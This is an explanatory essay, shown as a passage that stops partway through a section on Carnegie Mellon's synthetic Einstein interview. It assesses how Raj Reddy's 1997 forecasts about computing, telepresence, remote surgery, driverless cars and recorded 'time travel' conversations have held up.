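# Raj Reddy's "Teleportation, Time Travel, and Immortality": its predictions and how they have held up

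## The talk, the book and the central idea

"Teleportation, Time Travel, and Immortality" is a talk on the future of computing that the computer scientist Raj Reddy gave in San Jose, California, on 5 March 1997. Reddy took the three feats in the title from *Star Trek*. He expected cheap computing to give people a working substitute for each by about 2047, though he did not expect anyone to perform the feats themselves. Cameras and remotely controlled machines would substitute for teleportation, conversations with recorded people for time travel, and a clone that receives the record of a life for immortality.

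Reddy grew up in a village in southern India and made his career in speech recognition. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute lists him as its founding director, from 1979 to 1991, and as a winner of the 1994 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 1997 he was dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, and most of the machines he showed his audience came from the university.

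Reddy gave the talk at "The Next 50 Years of Computing" (ACM97), a three-day conference that the Association for Computing Machinery held for its fiftieth birthday. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, and his fellow organisers invited technologists to make forecasts, and more than 1,800 people came to hear them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forward Into Past at Meeting*. Gordon Bell, a developer of early minicomputers, advised betting against optimists in the short term. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft predicted that computers would match the power of the human brain within twenty to thirty years. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, said he would live to regret his predictions.

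Reddy spoke on the last day, straight after the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling. The programme in *ACM 1997* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists his talk under a different title, "How investments in computing research will pay off". That title also fits the text, because between the *Star Trek* passages Reddy repeatedly estimates how much money a piece of research would save the country.

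Reddy's talk is chapter 15 of *Talking Back to the Machine*, the second of two books that came out of the anniversary, which Peter Denning edited alone. People sometimes place it in the first, *Beyond Calculation* (1997), which Denning edited with Metcalfe, but none of the twenty chapters in the contents list at the University of York's *Books : reviews* is by Reddy. Springer, the publisher, lists the chapter as *Teleportation, Time Travel, and Immortality* (1999), while one library catalogue lists the book as *Talking back to the machine* (1998). The essay went online in February 2001 on the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as *Toward Teleportation, Time Travel and Immortality* (2001). That version keeps the introduction by the broadcaster James Burke, who wrongly dated Reddy's doctorate to 1963 (he finished it in 1966) and his Turing Award to 1995 (it was the 1994 award).

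### Bits for atoms

Reddy's central idea is to substitute bits for atoms. Where a physical thing or person cannot go, we can send or store information about it instead. Reddy borrowed the pairing of "bits" and "atoms", which Nicholas Negroponte, who had worked with him at a computing centre in Paris in the 1980s, made popular in *Being Digital* (1995). Reddy applied it to feats that physics seems to rule out.

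A surgeon could operate on a patient three thousand miles away, using a video feed to see the patient and motor commands to control instruments at the table. This would give the patient the surgeon's eyes and hands without moving the surgeon's body, which nobody knows how to do instantly. Reddy called the result the functional equivalent of teleportation, and he treated time travel and immortality the same way. A student who wants to question Einstein needs Einstein's answers but not a trip to the past. A person who wants to live on needs to preserve what Reddy called extragenetic experience, meaning everything learned and lived through that DNA does not carry.

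Put this way, the problem depends on quantities such as the number of cameras, operations per second and bits transmitted. An engineer can estimate what these will cost and when they will be available.

Judging a substitute requires deciding what the original feat was for. A video link serves a surgeon well but doesn't help someone who wants to eat dinner in Paris tonight. Reddy conceded each time that his substitute was "not quite" the thing itself. For immortality he settled for "close enough", which is a much bigger concession than it would be for a football match.

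Reddy based his dates on the observation that disk densities had been doubling about every eighteen months. At that rate, densities double ten times in fifteen years, so a given sum of money buys about a thousand times as much storage (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Over the fifty years to 2047, they would double 33 times, a factor of roughly ten billion.

From this he predicted three generations of personal computers. The giga-PC, expected in 2000 for under two thousand dollars, would perform a billion operations per second, hold a billion bits in memory and exchange data with the network at a billion bits per second. The tera-PC, with a thousand times the speed, memory and bandwidth, would follow by 2015, and the peta-PC by 2030.

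Reddy's timetable is a little faster than his own evidence supports. He put the doubling time for processors and memory at "twenty-four months or less", and at exactly twenty-four months a thousandfold gain takes twenty years. That would push the tera-PC back to 2020 and the peta-PC to 2040. Both dates still fall before 2047, so his conclusions hold, but the "or less" leaves a decade of slack in the intermediate forecasts. He also made allowance for a cartel or some unforeseen technological barrier getting in the way. By October 2000 he had become bolder. In Reddy's *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (2001), a talk that reworked the same three themes, disk capacity doubles every twelve months and bandwidth every eight.

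All of this predicts only when hardware will be available, not whether a lack of hardware is holding back a given invention. The essay's nearer-term forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Cars, books and reading lessons

Reddy thought the accident-avoiding car would be the first invention to make a large difference. His colleague Charles Thorpe described Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which began in 1984, when a typical research robot moved slowly indoors, tethered to a large computer. One of the later vehicles used a neural network that learned to steer from a human driver's example, and it had driven as far as a hundred kilometres, at speeds above 110 kilometres per hour. Navlab 5 then steered itself for more than 98 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego.

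The 98 percent figure is impressive, but it covers only steering; the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. On a drive of some 2,700 miles, the other 2 percent comes to about fifty miles in which a person had to take the wheel. The figure also doesn't measure accidents avoided, which was the point of the forecast.

Reddy put the toll of road accidents at about forty thousand deaths a year and a repair bill of 55 billion dollars. He said that eliminating half of the accidents would save enough to pay for all the basic research in information technology since 1947. That halving has not happened. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 42,013 road deaths in 1997 and estimated 39,345 for 2024. Because Americans now drive more, the death rate per hundred million miles fell further, from about 1.6 to 1.2. That is a drop of a quarter over twenty-seven years,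 and seat belts, airbags and better medical care probably account for part of it.

The driverless cars themselves did arrive. Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the university's *Meet the Robots* credits that win with setting off the industry. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

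If that holds up, Reddy was too modest about what the technology could do per mile, but the number of miles is still small. Americans drive 56.7 million miles about every nine minutes, and at the national rate one would expect less than one death over that distance, so the comparison cannot settle much about fatal crashes. *The Teruko Yata Memorial Lecture in Robotics*, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's announcement of a lecture by a former Waymo manager, ranks the service among "the most dramatic commercial adoptions in tech history". The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the country. Both descriptions are fair, because the service has grown quickly but still has far to go. Getting a car to drive itself took about two decades longer than one would have expected from the 98 percent figure, and replacing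 a national fleet is slower still.

The technology for a universal digital library was ready long before the permissions were. Reddy predicted that anyone would have instant access to all authored works, including books, newspapers, music, paintings and films. He had been working towards this for years. He told Markoff (2018), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy*, that his doctoral supervisor, John McCarthy, had suggested in the early 1970s that theses be put online. In the 1980s, he said, the two of them went to Provence to set up a centre for digitising French books, but the plan was never fully carried out. After stepping down as dean, Reddy worked on his own scanning effort, the Million Book Project.

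Google went much further and announced in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books. A US appeals court had found the scanning lawful in 2015, but the ruling covered search and short extracts. Readers still cannot open most of the in-copyright books in full, because of copyright rather than any limit on storage. By 2018 Reddy himself was giving talks on "universal copyright".

Reddy's prediction about music was nearly right. Listeners did throw away their CDs, and by 2024 streaming brought in 84 percent of US recorded-music revenue. He was wrong about the price, or at least its form. He suggested five cents a play, but the industry settled on a flat monthly fee. At his rate, twelve dollars a month would buy 240 plays, or eight a day, which a heavy listener can get through in a morning.

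The third of these forecasts was an automated reading coach. Jack Mostow's Project LISTEN at Carnegie Mellon had built a prototype on the university's speech recogniser. A child read a story aloud and the program followed along, ignoring false starts and repeated words. If the child got stuck, it supplied what was needed to finish the sentence. If the child missed an important word, it reread the words leading up to it, as a good teacher would, so that the context could prompt a second try. Mostow reported that the coach had the potential to cut reading mistakes by a factor of five and to let children understand material at least six months beyond what they could read alone.

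Those numbers measure how well a child reads with the coach at hand, not how much better the child reads the next day without it. The savings in the essay, 45 billion dollars a year from reducing illiteracy by a fifth, depend entirely on that later improvement. Reading coaches of this kind are now ordinary products, and one of them, Amira, descends from Project LISTEN. Yet in the 2024 national assessment, 40 percent of American fourth-graders scored below the basic level in reading, about the same share as in 1998. Many other things affected schools in that time, including a pandemic, so this is weak evidence against the coaches. It is better evidence that a working tutor is not enough to raise national literacy.

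Reddy also predicted that social systems, food, clothes and "mating rituals" would hardly be affected, and he repeated the list in 2000. This is the clearest miss among his near-term claims. The sociologists Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen reported in 2019 that about 2 percent of American heterosexual couples who got together in 1995 had met online, compared with 39 percent of those who got together in 2017. Introductions through friends dropped from 33 percent to 20 over the same period. Finding a partner through people one knows was a large part of the old system, and more couples now meet online than through friends, though the rituals proper, such as dinners and weddings, arguably look much as they did. Reddy already had the premise for predicting this change, since his next sentence listed "the way we interact with each other" among the things that would change profoundly.

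### No robot nation

Reddy did not discuss danger from machines in 1997, but by October 2000 the subject was hard to avoid. That spring Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had published an essay warning that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had predicted that machines would surpass people. *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* opens with Reddy's answer that no "robot nation" will arise.

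Reddy disagreed with the three because he thought progress depends on research money, and that nobody was going to spend it. He did not accuse them of a technical mistake. McCarthy had joked in 1978 that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the project coming after the conceptual breakthrough. Reddy thought both the project and the breakthroughs were missing. He said Congress had just raised the health research budget by $2.3 billion and the information technology budget by $125 million, a ratio of about eighteen to one. In his view, venture capitalists wanted products they could sell soon. He doubted that sponsors, who had never seen the point of chess playing or theorem proving, would pay billions for a robot that exceeds human abilities.

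The chess example was already weak, because IBM had chosen to pay for a computer that could beat the world champion. Its machine, Deep Blue, had defeated Garry Kasparov two months after the San Jose talk, and its builders collected a $100,000 prize that Ed Fredkin had endowed at Reddy's suggestion.

The funding premise is now false. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in AI infrastructure over four years. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, or some 30 billion in today's money, so Stargate is more than fifty times McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, which comes to around 9 billion. McCarthy was joking, and data centres are not research budgets, but no reasonable adjustment closes the gap. The leading AI companies also now compete at theorem proving, Reddy's other example of a task without sponsors. Investors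 still wanted quick returns, which Reddy counted as an obstacle, but this brought money into the field once machines that answer questions and write software turned out to have a market.

Researchers still argue about the missing concepts. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, warned in February 2026 of "overblown expectations", according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). In June Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, took the opposite view, saying that the new beings will soon be much smarter than people (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 2026). Even LeCun says human-level AI is years away, not that it "will not come to pass".

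Reddy's own account of speech recognition is the best evidence against his premise. He told Markoff that the field's huge recent progress had come from the same algorithms it had thirty or forty years earlier, run on a million times more computing power and trained on far more data. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which take thirty years at the 1997 talk's rate of one every eighteen months. The growth in computing described in that talk had therefore produced much of the progress that, in 2000, he thought only new ideas and billions in government funding could bring. Speech recognition may not represent all of intelligence, but it was Reddy's own field, and he misjudged what was limiting its progress.

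Reddy expected a new kind of person in place of robots. Some people would command thousands of software agents, programs that act on their owner's behalf, and would think and act a thousand times faster than "other mere mortals" without any implant or change to their genes. The agents would work more by recognition than by reasoning. Reddy's model was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who heard that a taxi had the number 1729 and replied at once that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (10³ + 9³ and 12³ + 1³). Ramanujan had presumably worked that out earlier and remembered it. Reddy reasoned that with near-infinite memory and bandwidth, agents could look up nearly everything this way, first in their owner's records and then in other people's, for free or for a fee.

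The thousandfold figure is loose, since Reddy's concrete example, a month's work in a day, is a speed-up of about thirty. A bigger problem is that agents that made their owner a thousand times faster would be doing nearly all of the thinking, and it is hard to see how they could do that while falling well short of the human-level AI he had just ruled out. He seems to have pictured agents that were very good at organizing and retrieving information. Today's commercial agents also plan, write programs and reason through problems, and they were developed with the same investment that funded the effort to build human-level AI.

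Reddy expected the techno-elite to keep to themselves and coexist peacefully with the rest of humanity, as millions of species do. He added that conflict would be rare, but that when it came it would be "an uneven contest", as when Native Americans confronted the settlers. This is a strange reassurance, because he had dismissed the threat from Joy's robots only to replace them with a small group of people who had the same advantage over everyone else. Eighteen years later, when Markoff asked about warnings of hostile machine intelligence, Reddy gave the same forecast. He compared the superhumans' attitude with his own towards chimpanzees, which he mostly leaves alone but might swat if they bother him.

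### Reddy's later views

In that 2018 interview, Reddy said the greater threat was that half of all people would lose their jobs, and that society would owe them an income, perhaps 30,000 dollars a year each. He has not been consistent about this. At a lecture in Qatar, covered in the Gulf Times article *Artificial intelligence in focus at CMU Q lecture*, he said that AI would end some jobs and create more. But in most of his recent statements, he assumes that AI will displace many workers and asks who should pay for it.

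He gave his fullest answer in December 2024, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity*. He said that with AI, everyone could in theory do a day's work in an hour. He proposed that governments guarantee displaced workers their old pay for ten years, then reduce it gradually to no less than half. He also said technology companies should retrain people for work that society needs, such as installing solar power in villages. If the companies refuse, he said, governments should tax them more and do the retraining themselves. He granted that wealth would stay unequal, but argued that if total wealth grew tenfold, everyone would have more, as had happened in his own village, where most people once could not afford a shirt.

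He also wants governments to require smartwatches that monitor everyone's health, so that the next pandemic need not bring lockdowns. He responded to the worry about authoritarian rule by saying that nobody raises it about driving licences. But in the same answer that described the compulsory watch, he said people would share their data only if they opted in, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement. That month he told an audience in Bengaluru that AI brings risks of surveillance and eroded privacy. The Deccan Herald's *AI can improve literacy, but poses dangers like Deepfake* (2024) reports that he called for laws making all data the property of the individual, and predicted that trillion-dollar companies would use their influence over legislation to resist them.

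In February 2026 he returned to the subject of education in a talk to the faculty of a technical institute in Hyderabad. He described each student carrying a personal AI model, an "Einstein in your pocket", that already covers every subject on the curriculum. IIIT-H's *Prof Raj Reddy on the Future of Education* records his advice to cut lecture content by half, have an AI tutor guide students one at a time, and allow the models in examinations. He warned that the models make mistakes, and said people still need to learn so that somebody can check the answers.

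Reddy's newest statement is an April 2026 keynote at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute. The abstract treats artificial general intelligence, which he once said nobody would fund, as something that may arrive and should be prepared for. He predicts that AI assistants and humanoid robots will do most skilled work at a tenth of today's cost. Food, housing, energy and health care will be provided as "Universal Basic Services", and people will supervise the robots and teach them new skills, or not work at all if they prefer. He calls this the Maharaja Model. It is hard to reconcile with a world in which social systems hardly change, and it reverses his forecast of 2000, in which the machines served a techno-elite rather than everybody.

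## Teleportation: being present at a distance

Reddy proposed three tests for a substitute for teleportation: watching the Super Bowl from the quarterback's position, repairing a robot that has fallen down on Mars, and performing surgery from three thousand miles away. All three are forms of telepresence, which means seeing, hearing and acting in a distant place through cameras, displays and remotely controlled machines. Surgeons met the surgery test in 2001, and broadcasters have met about half of the Super Bowl test. Engineers repair robots on Mars, but not in the way Reddy had in mind, because radio signals take minutes to get there and faster computers can't shorten the delay.

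### Kanade's soft camera

For his Super Bowl example, Reddy relied on the work of his Carnegie Mellon colleague Takeo Kanade. Television viewers can see a scene only from where the cameras are. *Virtualized Reality* (Kanade, Rander and Narayanan, 1997) described a medium in which viewers choose their own viewpoint, including places without a camera.

By late 1995 Kanade's group had mounted 51 cameras on a dome five metres across, all facing inwards at a space about three metres square and two metres high. A common signal synchronised the cameras, and each fed its own video recorder. The group digitised the tapes afterwards, so the system did not work live.

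A computer then worked out how far away each point in the scene was. A point appears in slightly different places in the pictures from two neighbouring cameras, and the nearer the point, the bigger the shift. For two cameras side by side, the shift is *d = fB/z*, where *B* is the distance between the cameras, *f* is their focal length in pixels, and *z* is the point's depth. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 320 pixels, a point 2.5 metres away shifts by 64 pixels, and a point about four centimetres farther back shifts by 63. At that distance, an error of one pixel therefore misplaces a point by about four centimetres.

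Moving the cameras farther apart makes a one-pixel error affect the estimated depth less, but it also makes the two pictures less alike, so the computer may match one stripe of a shirt with the next. Multibaseline stereo reduces these mistakes by comparing several views at once. For each possible depth, the computer calculates where the point should appear in every picture and adds up the mismatches. A wrong stripe may match in one pair of pictures, but it will rarely match at the same depth in all of them, so the true depth usually has the lowest total.

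Repeating this for every pixel gives a depth map for each camera. The software merges the maps into a surface of small triangles and colours it from the original pictures. A "soft camera" can then draw the scene from any position. Reddy showed his audience a baseball scene from the ball's point of view.

Reddy said that reconstructing a one-on-one basketball scene at video speed took about a teraflop, a trillion arithmetic operations per second. A football field would need ten thousand high-definition cameras, twenty petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops) and a hundred gigabytes of bandwidth. *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* changes the last figure to a terabit per second, which is nearly the same, since a hundred gigabytes is 800 gigabits. Twenty petaflops is twenty of Reddy's peta-PCs, and on his timetable no single personal computer would have that much power until the late 2030s.

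### Did the computers arrive on time?

Reddy forecast a giga-PC by 2000, a tera-PC by 2015 and a peta-PC by 2030. Eight months after the talk, in *The future of computing technology*, Reddy (1997) replaced "by" with "before" in the last two forecasts, making them slightly bolder. He expected operations, memory and bandwidth to rise together, but they have grown at very different rates.

The prediction about processing speed held up best. Intel and AMD both sold one-gigahertz processors in 2000. AMD's Radeon HD 4850, a $199 graphics card from 2008, performed a trillion operations per second seven years earlier than predicted.

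Whether the peta-PC has arrived depends on how many bits each number has. Nvidia rates its $1,999 GeForce RTX 5090, launched in January 2025, at 3,352 trillion operations per second. That would make it a peta-PC five years early, but the rating is for four-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros the chip can skip. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, which is enough for many AI models but would locate a ball on a hundred-yard field only to within about six yards. With 32-bit numbers, the usual choice for graphics, the card performs about 105 trillion operations per second, and with 64-bit numbers about 1.6 trillion.

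The 32-bit figure seems the fairest to use, because it is closest to the arithmetic Kanade's method needs. By that measure, graphics cards have doubled in speed about every thirty months since 2008, even as the price of the top card rose steeply. That is too slow for Reddy's dates, which would slip even if speed doubled every twenty-four months. Nvidia's previous top card, from 2022, could perform 83 trillion operations a second. If speed keeps improving at the rate it did between that card and the current one, a 32-bit peta-PC will arrive in about 2046.

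PC memory has fallen a decade behind the paper's predictions. Plenty of PCs had the predicted billion bits (125 megabytes) in 2000. The prediction for 2015 was a trillion bits (125 gigabytes), but a typical PC that year had about eight gigabytes. In 2025 Framework, a small American maker, began selling a desktop with 128 gigabytes for $1,999. PCs will not reach the thousand times as much that the peta-PC would need by 2030.

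Bandwidth is much further behind. The typical American home connection now downloads at around 300 megabits per second, still short of Reddy's gigabit target for 2000. One could argue that the giga-PC itself was on time, since Apple made a gigabit network port standard on its Power Mac in July 2000, at prices from $1,599. But at home these machines typically went online through a 56-kilobit modem, about eighteen thousand times slower than the port.

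Bell and Gray (1997) predicted this in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, their chapter of *Beyond Calculation*. They called the last few miles of wire to the home the bottleneck and expected copper to remain in use for another ten to twenty-five years. Laying fibre to homes requires digging up streets, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip requires no such work. Reddy's terabit football game would need the capacity of more than three thousand typical home connections.

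### The quarterback's view

CBS used EyeVision, an offshoot of Kanade's project, at the Super Bowl in January 2001. It had 33 robotic cameras around the stadium, according to Next TV's *EyeVision is an eye opener*, and a sweep of about 270 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). CBS used it to replay Jamal Lewis's dive for the end zone when the New York Giants disputed the Baltimore Ravens touchdown. EyeVision stepped through the pictures from one camera after another. It built no 3D model, so it could show the field only from where its cameras were, on the second deck.

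Intel got much closer. Darrow (2017), in *NFL Opener to Highlight Intel's Latest Video Wizardry*, reported that the company had equipped 11 stadiums and could show a touchdown pass as the quarterback Tom Brady had seen it. Intel later had 38 cameras in each of 15 stadiums, according to Front Office Sports. This is almost exactly Reddy's example, though he had allowed for ten thousand cameras. NBC used 145 to cover the whole of the February 2026 game, according to NBC Sports' *Super Bowl LX on NBC, Peacock, Telemundo & Universo* (2026). But Intel offered replays of selected moments, and viewers could not watch a live game from Brady's viewpoint. Intel closed its sports business in 2021.

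Replays have since become faster and more realistic. Streaming Media's *Volumetric video won gold at the Olympics. Is an Oscar next* contrasts the replays at the 2026 Winter Olympics with earlier ones, which were often delayed and poor in quality. Arcturus, a company that makes 3D sports replays, can show the action from a contestant's point of view using cameras about the size of a fist. In an interview with Rubloff in *Inside Arcturus*, the company's chief technology officer, Devin Horsman, still named real-time speed as the most valuable problem left to solve.

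LiveSplats, a Carnegie Mellon system meant for live games, shows the size of that problem. It represents a scene as millions of small translucent blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. For each player, the software starts with a model standing with arms outstretched, finds the player's joints in the camera pictures, and moves the model into the same pose. It then adjusts the blobs until they match the pictures. The court stays fixed, so the software updates only its colours and shadows.

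Huang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of the Coliseum*, tested this on computer-generated basketball games with 89 virtual cameras. Each frame took 5.2 seconds at about a quarter of high-definition resolution, while live video at thirty frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame. They also gave the software the players' exact poses because some cameras were too far away for it to find them.

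No frame depends on the one before, so a broadcaster could give successive frames to different machines. Keeping up with the game would take about 158 machines, each with one graphics processor per player, one for the ball and one for the court. With ten players, that is about 1,900 processors with a combined peak of about 45 petaflops, more than twice what Reddy allowed for an entire football field. Viewers would still see the game several seconds late. Lindahl (2026), in *SCS Researchers Reimagine How Audiences Experience Live Sporting Events*, also lists glare, reflections and the moving ball as obstacles. Fernando De la Torre, who leads the work, told TribLive that people will watch sport this way in five years. The arithmetic doesn't rule that out, but broadcasters would have to pay for the processors or researchers would have to find a much faster method.

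Broadcasters have found a cheaper way to do it live by sending the players' movements without their appearance. The NFL already has 32 cameras at each stadium for measurement, boundary replays and tracking players' limbs, according to Sports Video Group's *NFL Deep Dive* (2025). Pennington's *Gap Between Live Sports and Gaming Nears Primetime* (2026) reported tests of video-game versions of live matches. In October the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, announced a virtual broadcast of Bayern Munich against Borussia Dortmund in which the players would appear as Playmobil toys, according to Priestley's *Bundesliga plans virtual broadcast of Der Klassiker featuring Playmobil Harry Kane* (2026).

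This needs little data. If each of 22 players is represented by thirty points, each point is three 16-bit numbers, and the system sends them fifty times a second, the total is 1.6 megabits per second. That is about 600,000 times less than Reddy's terabit, and an ordinary home connection can carry it easily. The viewer's own device can then draw the match from any position. So a fan can see the player's view in a lifelike replay or a live animation, but not yet in lifelike live pictures, which is what Reddy described.

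### Operating from another continent

Jacques Marescaux and Michel Gagner passed Reddy's test on 7 September 2001, four and a half years after he set it. From New York, they used a robot called Zeus, controlled over a dedicated fibre-optic link, to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, about 3,900 miles away. Marescaux and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the average delay between a hand movement and its appearance on the surgeon's screen was 155 milliseconds. The operation took 54 minutes, and the patient had no complications.

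Remote surgery did not quickly become routine. Mehran Anvari in Hamilton, Ontario, carried out 21 operations on patients in North Bay, 400 kilometres away, with delays of about 140 milliseconds and no serious complications during surgery. But in 2003 a rival bought the maker of the Zeus surgical robot and discontinued the machine, and for years few surgeons had both a suitable robot and a reliable connection.

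The recent evidence is better. A Chinese trial published in the *BMJ* in January 2026 randomly assigned 72 patients who needed prostate or kidney surgery to a remote surgeon or one in the same hospital. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, with average delays of roughly 20 to 48 milliseconds. They did no worse than the local surgeons. In June 2025 Vipul Patel operated from Orlando, Florida, on a 67-year-old man with prostate cancer in Angola, about 7,000 miles away.

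The trial is good evidence that distance doesn't make ordinary operations fail more often, but it is too small to show much about rare, serious complications. If a complication occurs in none of 36 remote patients, its true rate could still be as high as 8 percent.

Remote surgery is now limited less by distance than by the staff and equipment needed at the patient's hospital, which include an expensive robot, an anaesthetist, nurses, and a surgeon who can take over if the connection fails. It therefore helps well-equipped hospitals that lack a particular specialist, but does much less for the remote communities Reddy hoped telemedicine would serve, which usually lack the other staff and equipment too.

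### Why Mars is different

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 3,000 miles and back, a delay a remote surgeon barely notices. Mars is between 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, depending on the planets' orbits, so a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there. An engineer who moved a robot's arm on Mars would wait at least six minutes to see whether it had moved, more than seven thousand times as long as the surgeon.

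Reddy knew that the speed of light could be a problem. In the 2000 talk, he calculated that a terabit connection across the United States, with a round trip of about 30 milliseconds, would send 30 billion bits before the first acknowledgement came back. Yet he repeated the Mars example there without doing the same calculation for it. More bandwidth would let the robot send better pictures but would not reduce the delay.

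NASA's engineers have made repairs by planning slowly and sending instructions in batches. In December 2016 the mechanism that pushes the Curiosity rover's drill forward stopped working properly. The engineers spent more than a year learning to press the drill down with the rover's arm instead, practising on a duplicate in California, and Curiosity drilled successfully again in May 2018. They could not fix the InSight lander's heat probe, which failed to dig itself into the soil. They pushed on it with the scoop on the lander's arm, which is about as close as anyone has come to Reddy's scene, but gave up in January 2021 after nearly two years of attempts.

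The robot must handle anything that has to happen quickly by itself. The Perseverance rover photographs the ground ahead and steers around rocks without help, and it has done about 90% of its driving this way. A robot would need the same kind of independence to pick itself up after a fall. Such a robot would solve Reddy's problem better than telepresence, but it would no longer make a person present on Mars in any sense.

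### Calls and headsets

A version of Kanade's soft camera is now on sale for meetings. Google Beam, which HP sells for $24,999 plus a software licence, films a caller with six cameras and builds a 3D model. The screen shows each of the viewer's eyes a slightly different picture, so the other person appears to be sitting across the table, with no need for a headset or glasses. In Google's tests of an earlier version, people remembered about 28 percent more of a conversation than after an ordinary video call. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the company behind the product, and Google has announced customers without saying how much they use it.

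Headsets are cheaper but less popular for this purpose. Apple's Vision Pro costs $3,499 and shows callers as 3D likenesses of themselves. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped 390,000 in 2024 and expected only 45,000 more in the last quarter of 2025. Meta has sold far more Quest headsets, whose cheapest recent model started at $299, but mainly for games. It closed Workrooms, its app for virtual meetings, in February 2026. heise's *Volumetric videos overcome a major hurdle on the path to the mainstream* reports that lifelike 3D recordings of people can now stream to headsets over a fast, stable connection, so picture quality is becoming less of a barrier.

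People adopted flat video, which is apparently close enough to being there for most meetings. In 2023, Microsoft reported 320 million monthly users of Teams, its meeting and messaging software.

### Would people still travel?

Two speakers at ACM97 doubted that people would want to live this way. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, expected people to do more in the physical world than over a network. Vint Cerf told the conference there was "too much desire for human interaction", the Los Angeles Times reported. Bell and Gray, by contrast, predicted that telepresence for work would be the "killer" application, and that within a decade users would spend at least a quarter of their time on it. Their definition of telepresence included email and voicemail, which makes the forecast easier to meet than it sounds.

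Remote work is the best test of the disagreement. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days from home in 2019, more than 60 percent in the spring of 2020, and a little over a quarter since 2023. Video calling was cheap well before 2020, but it did not change work habits until the pandemic put everyone on the same software at once. Afterward, most of those who had been able to work from home did not go back to the office full-time.

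Splitting the week between home and office seems a sensible compromise. Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,612 employees of the travel company Trip.com to work either entirely in the office or two days a week at home. Resignations fell by a third in the group that worked partly at home, and the researchers found no harm to performance. But Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav found that pairs working over video came up with fewer ideas than pairs in the same room, about 15 compared with 17, though they were just as good at choosing the best one.

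Travel fits Mead and Cerf's view better. People kept making trips to be somewhere, and UN Tourism counted about 1.5 billion international tourist arrivals in 2025, a record and roughly two and a half times the 1997 number. Business travel is the exception. People gave up some of the trips they had made in order to talk, and spending on business travel was still below its 2019 level after inflation.

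## Time travel: conversations with recorded people

Reddy's substitute for time travel was meant to let people talk with someone who had died, which a video call cannot do. He expected that teacher and student would no longer need to share a time or a place. To illustrate this, he played a film in which Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, taught a hall of present-day students and took questions from schoolchildren, professors and a housewife who asked about his socks. The company behind the film hoped to offer families a similar service that would let people "converse with" their great-great-great-grandchildren.

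That phrase is an overstatement. Descendants could question a recording of their ancestor and hear replies, but the ancestor would learn nothing about them. Information would travel only forwards in time, as it does in a letter. The recording would improve on a letter by letting them ask for a particular part.

One-way communication suits lectures better than the rest of teaching. In the film, a student wonders who will grade the work, and a friend points to a row of teaching assistants dressed as Einstein. Recorded lectures have since become free and plentiful, but Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that only about 3 percent of people who joined Harvard's and MIT's open online courses in 2017–18 finished them. Many had never meant to finish. Still, a teacher on video, who unlike Reddy's Einstein could not answer questions, was not enough to get most of them through a course.

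### How the synthetic Einstein worked

Scott Stevens, Don Marinelli and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon invented the synthetic interview, which answers a user's question by playing the best match from a set of recorded answers. No such recordings of Einstein existed, so the team filmed Jerry Mayer, an actor who had written a one-man play about him. They decided what to film by asking people, from fourth-graders to physicists, what they would ask Einstein.

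Kiernan (1998) reported in *Multimedia Data Base at Carnegie Mellon Lets You 'Interview' Albert Einstein* that Mayer recorded about 500 clips. Between 90 and 95 percent re-create things Einstein said or wrote. The researchers made up the rest, about 25 to 50 clips, including one in which Einstein discusses what scientists found in his brain after his death. Mayer also spoke clear, unaccented English, which Einstein did not.

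The user spoke into a microphone, and the university's Sphinx-II software turned the speech into text. Its vocabulary was the 5,000 most common English words and at least 1,000 more that suited the interviewee, such as "violin", "quantum" and "Ulm". In *Synthetic Interviews*, Marinelli and Stevens put the minimum equipment at a 90-megahertz Pentium with 32 megabytes of memory, about a quarter of the memory Reddy's giga-PC would have. So the interviews could run on existing computers, unlike the football dome, which needed better ones.

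Finding the right clip was harder. The patent, *Method and apparatus for capturing and presenting digital data*, uses the example question "When will Mars be colonized?" The program first discards very common words, leaving "Mars" and "colonized". It then searches four indexes, which cover the questions the interviewee answered, the answers, words related to the questions, and words related to the answers. A thesaurus supplies "colony", "resettle" and "planet", so the user doesn't have to match the interviewer's exact wording.

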